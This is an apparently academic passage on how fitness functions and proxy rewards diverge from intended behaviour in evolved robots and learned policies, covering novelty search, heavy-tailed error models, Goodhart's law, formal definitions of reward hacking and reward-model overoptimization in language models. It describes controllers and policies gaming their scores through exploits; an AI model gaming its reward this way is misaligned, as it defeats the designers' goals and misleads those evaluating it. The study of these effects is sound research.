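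The energy term in Gomes and colleagues' charging task was also meant to help the search get started, but they added it to the survival score, and a third of the runs ended with robots that stood still or blocked the charger. If energy and survival had been separate objectives, a motionless swarm would still have had a place on the Pareto front for saving energy. A swarm that occasionally kept one robot alive would have had a place too, because no motionless swarm could match its survival, and selection would have been less likely to eliminate it. This follows from how the method works, but whether such swarms would go on to share the charger would have to be tested in a new experiment.

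Nelson and colleagues suggest another way round the bootstrap problem. The designer starts with a tailored score, and once the robots have some chance of succeeding, replaces it with an aggregate score and lets them compete with one another. This still requires a good first score, because robots that learn to game it may never reach the stage where they are scored on the outcome.

### Rewarding new behaviour

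Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, drops the task score from selection altogether. It rewards a controller for behaving differently from those already tried. In the form that Gomes and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a few numbers that describe what a controller does in a trial.
2. The program runs each controller and records these numbers.
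3. It finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The controller's novelty is its average distance from them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour.
4. Controllers with high novelty become parents.
5. If a behaviour's novelty is above a threshold, the program adds it to the archive, so repeating that behaviour later earns little.

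Scoring swarms by novelty removes the reward for standing still in the charging task. The invented example below describes each swarm by the fraction of robots that survive and their average energy as a fraction of a full battery. The other behaviours on record come from three swarms that hardly moved, with no survivors and average energies of 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40. A swarm's novelty is its average distance from the two nearest of these behaviours.

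| New swarm | Survivors | Average energy | Fitness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Drives at full speed, never finds the charger | 0 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.185 |
| One robot parks on the charger | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

The fitness function gives the motionless swarm twice the score of the fast one. Novelty search scores the fast swarm much higher, and that swarm is more likely to come across the charger. Once parked robots become common in the archive, they too will score low, so the search will move on to other behaviours.

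Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search did not get stuck the way ordinary evolution did, and was especially good at getting evolution started. It found good solutions to the charging task when they described behaviour with a few numbers summarising a whole trial. On tasks where the fitness function did not mislead the search, its solutions were about as good as ordinary evolution's. It also found a wider variety of solutions, some with simpler networks.

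The description of behaviour is itself a proxy for the differences that matter to the task. In the example, robots that spin at full speed in one place would produce the same two numbers as robots that search the arena. Novelty search would treat the two behaviours as the same, which Gomes and colleagues call conflation, and once one was in the archive, the other would score almost nothing for novelty.

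A more detailed description can instead make the search too broad. If it includes every turn a robot makes, the search could spend its time on endless variations unrelated to charging. In the charging task, some of the descriptions that Gomes and colleagues tried broadened the search too much and made it less effective.

Adding the fitness function back into novelty search improved the results. One variant sums fitness and novelty, and another lets controllers reproduce only if their fitness passes a threshold that rises during the run. In both variants, any fault in the fitness function can again have some influence on selection.

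Even pure novelty search needs a measure for choosing the final controller. If it found one controller that switched correctly in the Wankelmut task and another that waited, and the researchers chose between them by cumulative reward, they would choose the one that waited.

### Rewarding varied sensor readings

In the mazes where Lehman and Stanley first tested novelty search, they described a robot's behaviour by where it ended up, which requires someone to track its position. Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, proposed a score that a robot can calculate for itself. They grouped similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands into states, then calculated how evenly the robot divided its time among many states:

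F = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the fraction of time spent in state i. This quantity is called entropy, and Delarboulas and colleagues call the score curiosity. A robot that never moves experiences only one state and scores zero. A robot in the middle of an empty room does no better by moving, because its sensors have nothing to detect.

Delarboulas and colleagues warn that the score could also reward a robot for dancing in front of a wall or in a corner, though they mention this only as a possibility. Suppose a dancing robot divides its time equally among eight states. It scores log 8, or about 2.08 with natural logarithms. Suppose another robot patrols the whole arena, sees nothing nearby for 70 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally among 15 other states. It scores only 1.42, although it experiences twice as many states as the dancer.

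Researchers tested whether curiosity led to real exploration by measuring the percentage of floor squares that robots visited at least 2, 5 or 10 times in two simulated mazes. They compared curiosity with novelty search, the corridor formula and a variant called discovery. The discovery score passes a record of visited states from parent to offspring and rewards the offspring for reaching states that its ancestors rarely or never visited. They ran each method 11 times, with 2,000 trials per run.

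The ranking depended on which controllers were counted. Among the 100 best controllers, novelty search clearly covered the most ground in the easier maze, with 54 per cent of squares visited at least twice and 21 per cent at least ten times. Curiosity did about as well in the harder maze, which had more varied surroundings. Among all the controllers produced during the runs, curiosity did best, and the corridor formula also beat novelty search.

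The first count is more useful to a designer who needs a finished controller, because the second includes thousands of controllers that nobody would keep. But even the first count combines the visits of 100 controllers, so it doesn't show how much of the maze any one robot patrolled.

Using sensor readings as a proxy affected where the robots went. Curious robots stayed near the walls, because open floor always produced the same readings. Robots evolved with novelty search, which rewarded different end points, also explored the interior, but they visited the chambers farthest from the start less often than the curious robots did.

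With the discovery score, the 100 best controllers were mostly the last 100 of the run. Their ancestors had already experienced the common states, so these later controllers earned their scores by exploring little except the corners. The highest scorer would therefore have been a poor choice for a designer who wanted one robot to patrol the maze. Together, though, the 100 controllers and their ancestors covered almost as much of the mazes as the other methods did.

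## When stronger selection separates the score from the behaviour

Changing the fitness function changes which shortcuts pay, but every score described so far can rise for reasons other than better behaviour. A simple formula helps to show when stronger selection still improves the behaviour and when it does not. Write a controller's score as

S = T + E,

where T is its intended quality, in the units of the score, and E is everything else that moves the score. A lucky starting position, a fault in the simulator or a proxy satisfied by the wrong behaviour all belong to E.

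Any score can be split this way, because E is defined as S − T. The formula predicts nothing without a description of how T and E vary among the controllers that the search can reach.

### Independent, normal errors

Suppose that T and E each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that knowing one says nothing about the other. Let their standard deviations be σT and σE. A controller that scores s above average then has an expected T that is above average by

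s × σT² / (σT² + σE²).

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so T keeps rising with the score, but by less than the score does. If σT is 3 and σE is 4, the fraction is 9/25, or 0.36. The table applies this fraction to the best of a growing number of random controllers. All values are relative to the average.

| Random controllers tried | Best score | Its expected T | Its expected E |
|---|---|---|---|
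| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 100,000 | 21.9 | 7.9 | 14.0 |

Trying 100,000 controllers instead of 10 raises the best score by about 14 points but that controller's actual quality by only about 5. This is a mild form of weak divergence, because the highest scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest problem of its kind to solve, since a designer can discount the score by the right fraction. The discount makes the estimate of quality more accurate but doesn't change the ranking.

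The winner will also score lower when tested again. If E is only luck in the trials, the best of 1,000 controllers scores 16.2 during selection and averages 5.8 in new trials under the same conditions. A drop on retesting is evidence of gaming only if it is larger than luck would produce.

### Errors with heavy tails

The score gains from faults like Feldt's overflow seem to have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Most brake programs would gain nothing from such a fault, and a few gain an enormous amount.

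In this invented example, half of all controllers are good (T = 10) and half are useless (T = 0). E is independent of T and has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. It is normally distributed in one version and heavy-tailed in the other, where its probability density is proportional to 1/(9 + E²)². For the heavy-tailed version, the last column shows roughly how many random controllers a search must try to find one that scores at least this high.

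| Score | Expected T, normal E | Expected T, heavy-tailed E | Controllers tried per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 340 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 1.3 million |

A good controller scores 50 if its error E is 40, and a useless one scores 50 if E is 50. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an E of 40 is only 2.4 times as likely as an E of 50, so many controllers that score 50 are useless. At a score of 200, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the high scorers are hardly better than a random sample. If the errors are normal, an E of 40 is vastly more likely than an E of 50, though no realistic search would produce either.

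Expected T peaks at a score of about 10.8, which about one controller in six exceeds, and falls at higher scores, so this is strong divergence. Expected T falls towards T's average of 5 but never below it, because E is independent of T.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general results of this kind. With an exponential error, which has a tail between these two, the goal levels off. In the example, it would stay at 9.7 for every score above 10. With a power-law error whose tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

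They also give a rule of thumb for heavy tails. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half of all candidates for a correlation of 0.9, and 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough and may be too cautious. In the example the correlation is 0.86, so the rule advises against selecting fewer than the top 60 per cent, although expected T keeps improving until selection narrows to about the top 17 per cent.

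### Errors bought with quality

T and E are not independent if a controller can gain E only by neglecting the task. Suppose a robot divides its effort between the task and an exploit, and gains three points of E for each point of T it gives up.

| Controller | Effort spent on the exploit | T | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Competent | 0% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Skilled | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
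| Skilled, half exploiting | 50% | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Skilled, fully exploiting | 100% | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The score S and the quality of the intended behaviour T rise together until the search finds the exploit. After that, each shift of effort towards the exploit raises S and lowers T, until none of the intended behaviour is left. Selection favours this shift whenever losing one point of T adds more than one point of E, the exploit's contribution to the score. The cumulative reward in the Wankelmut task had this effect because an agent had to stop switching to collect points for waiting.

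When there is a trade-off, T can fall far below the average of a random population. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case. The measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their distribution has the thickest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting for higher values of the measure then drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity.

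### What a falling curve can identify

In Birattari and colleagues' swarm experiment, T is the score on physical robots and E is the simulated score minus T. Normal errors independent of T can't by themselves explain why T fell late in the runs, because T would have kept rising with the simulated score. Heavy-tailed errors and a trade-off between T and E would both produce a fall, and a curve of average scores does not distinguish between them.

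Measuring T and E separately in many controllers might show whether the errors are independent of task performance or trade off against it. If they are independent, controllers with a high E should be no worse at the task than others. If there is a trade-off, they should be worse. The sample must not be selected by score, because selection can make T and E seem to trade off even when they are independent. Among controllers that all score about 100, for example, one with a T of 70 must have an E of about 30, and one with a T of 40 must have an E of about 60. But an unselected sample may contain no controller that has found the exploit, and it would then provide no evidence about a trade-off.

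It would be better evidence against independence if T fell below the average of the random starting population. In most robot tasks T can't fall that far, because random controllers already achieve almost nothing.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The adage about measures and targets comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular wording is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the collapse can happen:

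- **Regressional.** Selecting for the measure also selects for the difference between measure and goal. Their model is the goal plus normal noise, and they say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.
- **Extremal.** Selection leads to a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Either the measure was a simplification that suited only ordinary cases, or the relationship really changes.
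- **Causal.** Whoever uses the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters grades changes the measure and leaves the learning as it was.
- **Adversarial.** Someone else with different goals exploits the measure, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

A designer who only selects among evolved controllers mostly faces regressional and extremal effects. Feldt's overflow is a clear extremal case, because the recorded force tracked the true force up to a limit and was unrelated to it beyond that. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal label for interventions, so it does not cover the box-pushing robots, even though they activated their sensors by driving against walls instead of boxes. They treat an overlooked extra cause of the measure, here the wall, as a source of regressional or extremal effects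 under selection. The adversarial label requires an agent with its own goals, and it is hard to describe a controller that way when it consists of sixteen weights that a program copied because they scored well.

The four variants do not correspond exactly to the assumptions about E. A trade-off that appears only once the search has found an exploit is extremal. Heavy-tailed noise has a regressional mechanism, because selection picks up noise along with quality, but its results are much worse than in the normal model. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because they do not show up in typical cases.

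Manheim and Garrabrant also mention evolution as an important special case of selection pressure. An exploit that one random controller in a million has can spread through most of a population within a few generations. The distributions of T and E at generation 200 are then nothing like those at the start. The tables above describe one round of selection from a fixed population, so they can't be used to predict a whole run.

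### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy could ever make things worse. They worked with reinforcement learning, where a controller is called a policy and earns a reward at each step. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way:

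J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards of a policy under the two reward functions.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. The proxy and the owner's true reward are then a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy and the true reward never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders.

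That safety disappears if the robot can also clean a room some of the time. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner.

The main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies includes every small adjustment to at least one policy, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation. Suppose the true reward is 1 per visit to either of two places, and the proxy gives 1 for the first place and 0.9 for the second. A policy that makes 10 visits to each has a true reward of 20 and a proxy reward of 19. If it can be adjusted to make 9 and 11.05 visits, its true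 reward rises to 20.05 but its proxy reward falls to 18.95, so even this slight error in the proxy reverses the order of the two policies. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum does not prevent such reversals, because small adjustments are available there too.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It fails for finite sets of policies, where there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that differ in a meaningful way. The corridor formula has the right form because it averages a value over time steps, but Krčah's score, the greatest height reached, does not. A small fixed network also can't produce every adjustment to its behaviour. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect hackable scores in evolved robots, but doesn't prove that the scores are hackable.

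Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. If the goal is to complete laps, the corridor formula is hackable, since it ranks a robot shuttling at full speed above one that laps at half speed. The real Kheperas evolved with it drove laps anyway. The definition of hackability also counts ranking reversals that hardly matter, such as a low proxy score for an excellent behaviour that no search would ever find.

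### Reward models and later definitions

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured in detail how score relates to quality in language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in their place and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's outputs to serve as proxies, then optimised answers to score well on these proxies.

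The gold score first rose and then fell. When the program generated n answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 (d of about 2.4), then tested it successfully up to 60,000 (d of about 3.2). In their experiments, larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores.

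"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that if the proxy score had differed from the gold score only by independent normal noise, stronger selection could only have raised the gold score, so something else must have caused it to fall. The experiments used language models of the GPT-3 generation, and the gold score, which stood in for the truth, came from another neural network, so the numbers do not carry over to robots.

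Later work has related such curves to the shape of the errors and revised the definition of hacking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results about tails date from 2024, and Majka and El-Mhamdi have since removed the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects Skalse and colleagues' definition as too restrictive, because almost no proxy passes it. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward in the behaviour of a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition, calling such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

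This version of the definition is closer to what a robot designer wants to know. If the hand-coded Wankelmut controller is the reference, the agents that waited below the threshold fall short. But the definition applies only to the end point of optimisation, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to stop at generation 64 or 256.

### Measured agreement in robot design

Designers can check a proxy directly by measuring the target for a sample of designs. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the designs' ranking on the proxy with their ranking on the target. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

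Debnath and Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, searched for body designs for simulated legged robots. Training a controller for every body would have been slow, so they scored each body by how far it moved when its joints followed a fixed wave-like signal. They then trained controllers for some of the bodies, using the same reward, to test whether the quick score predicted performance after training.

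Over 28 bodies, the rank correlation was 0.007. The researchers then corrected an error in how the program mounted the limbs and built 31 new bodies, for which the correlation was 0.35 (p = 0.0501). They read this as weak evidence that the proxy carries some information, but too little to rank bodies by. They say they could not re-verify the second correlation because they had only the coefficients from the program's output, not the results for each body.

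The correction may not have improved the agreement. Rough 95 per cent intervals for the correlation are −0.37 to 0.38 in the earlier sample and 0.00 to 0.63 in the later one, so both samples could have the same underlying correlation. The later sample also included three bodies that the search had selected for their high proxy scores. If those three trained well, they could account for part of the increase.

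Debnath and Choudhury also trained controllers for 672 final designs from 28 search methods. The methods' rankings by proxy score and by trained performance had a correlation of only 0.17 (p = 0.39). The method that did best after training ranked near the bottom on the proxy, but it had returned the same body in all 24 of its runs, so its result reflects a single design. These comparisons show that the proxy was a poor guide to trained performance, but not that the two diverged as selection grew stronger, because nobody plotted trained performance against the strength of selection.

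*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) depends on a similar agreement to save computing time. A language model writes and revises reward functions for a simulated robot that moves through crowds. In the first stage, a program checks whether each reward function ranks stored robot paths in the same order as simple rules that favour success and progress over collisions. In the second, it trains a small controller with each reward function for 8,000 steps. It trains full controllers only in the third stage, for 10 million steps each. The first two stages are useful only if reward functions that do well in them also do well after full training.

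Zhao and colleagues say that they tested this with rank correlations between the stages, but they give no measured values and state only that a correlation above 0.5 would indicate effective guidance. They show instead that the distributions of performance look alike across the stages, with the last two nearly identical, but this does not establish that the stages rank the reward functions similarly. If three reward functions score 1, 2 and 3 in one stage and 3, 2 and 1 in the next, the distributions are identical and the rank correlation is −1.

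Their other results are more persuasive. Robots trained with the reward functions from the first stage reached their goal in 90.1 per cent of trials, against 89.4 per cent with a hand-designed reward. This rose to 92.9 per cent after the second stage and 93.2 per cent after the third. The low-compute stages therefore found useful reward functions, whether or not they ranked them correctly.

The measure of the target behaviour can also be wrong. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid by reinforcement learning and tested how well it withstood pushes. In one test, 88 per cent of the robots fell after a push of 0.5 m/s from one side, but only 50 per cent fell after a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side. All the robots had started together, so every push hit them at the same point in their stride. Testing more robots this way would not have corrected the error. When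 the pushes came at random moments, stronger pushes caused more falls, as expected. Bora reports a single line of training on one robot, but any evaluation after training that starts a walking robot the same way each time could have this fault.

### Ordinary designs and the highest scorers

Even an accurate, high correlation can be misleading when it comes from ordinary designs. Suppose a designer measures 1,000 controllers and the proxy puts 999 of them in the right order. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy and scores highest, although it does the task worst. The rank correlation over all 1,000 is still 0.994, but a search that keeps the top scorer chooses the worst controller.

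A correlation describes the whole sample, with each controller counting about equally, whereas selection keeps only the highest scorers. In the example with good and useless controllers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.86 whether the errors are normal or heavy-tailed, because it depends only on the standard deviations. At a score of 50, almost every controller is good if the errors are normal, but three in ten are useless if they are heavy-tailed. A sample of 31 bodies would rarely include a score above 20.

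A search also creates designs that the sample never contained. The first stage of EvoNav evaluates reward functions on stored paths, but a controller trained for 10 million steps to maximise one of those functions may move in ways unlike any stored path. Conversely, if random bodies all move about equally badly, chance can hide a real relationship that would show up among better bodies.

To learn whether the score still tracks the intended behaviour among the highest-scoring controllers, a designer has to select the top scorer from samples of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 controllers, repeat this several times at each size, and measure the intended behaviour of each winner. In the heavy-tailed example, the winners' expected quality would be lower at 100,000 than at 1,000, even though the correlation between score and behaviour over the whole population would be the same.
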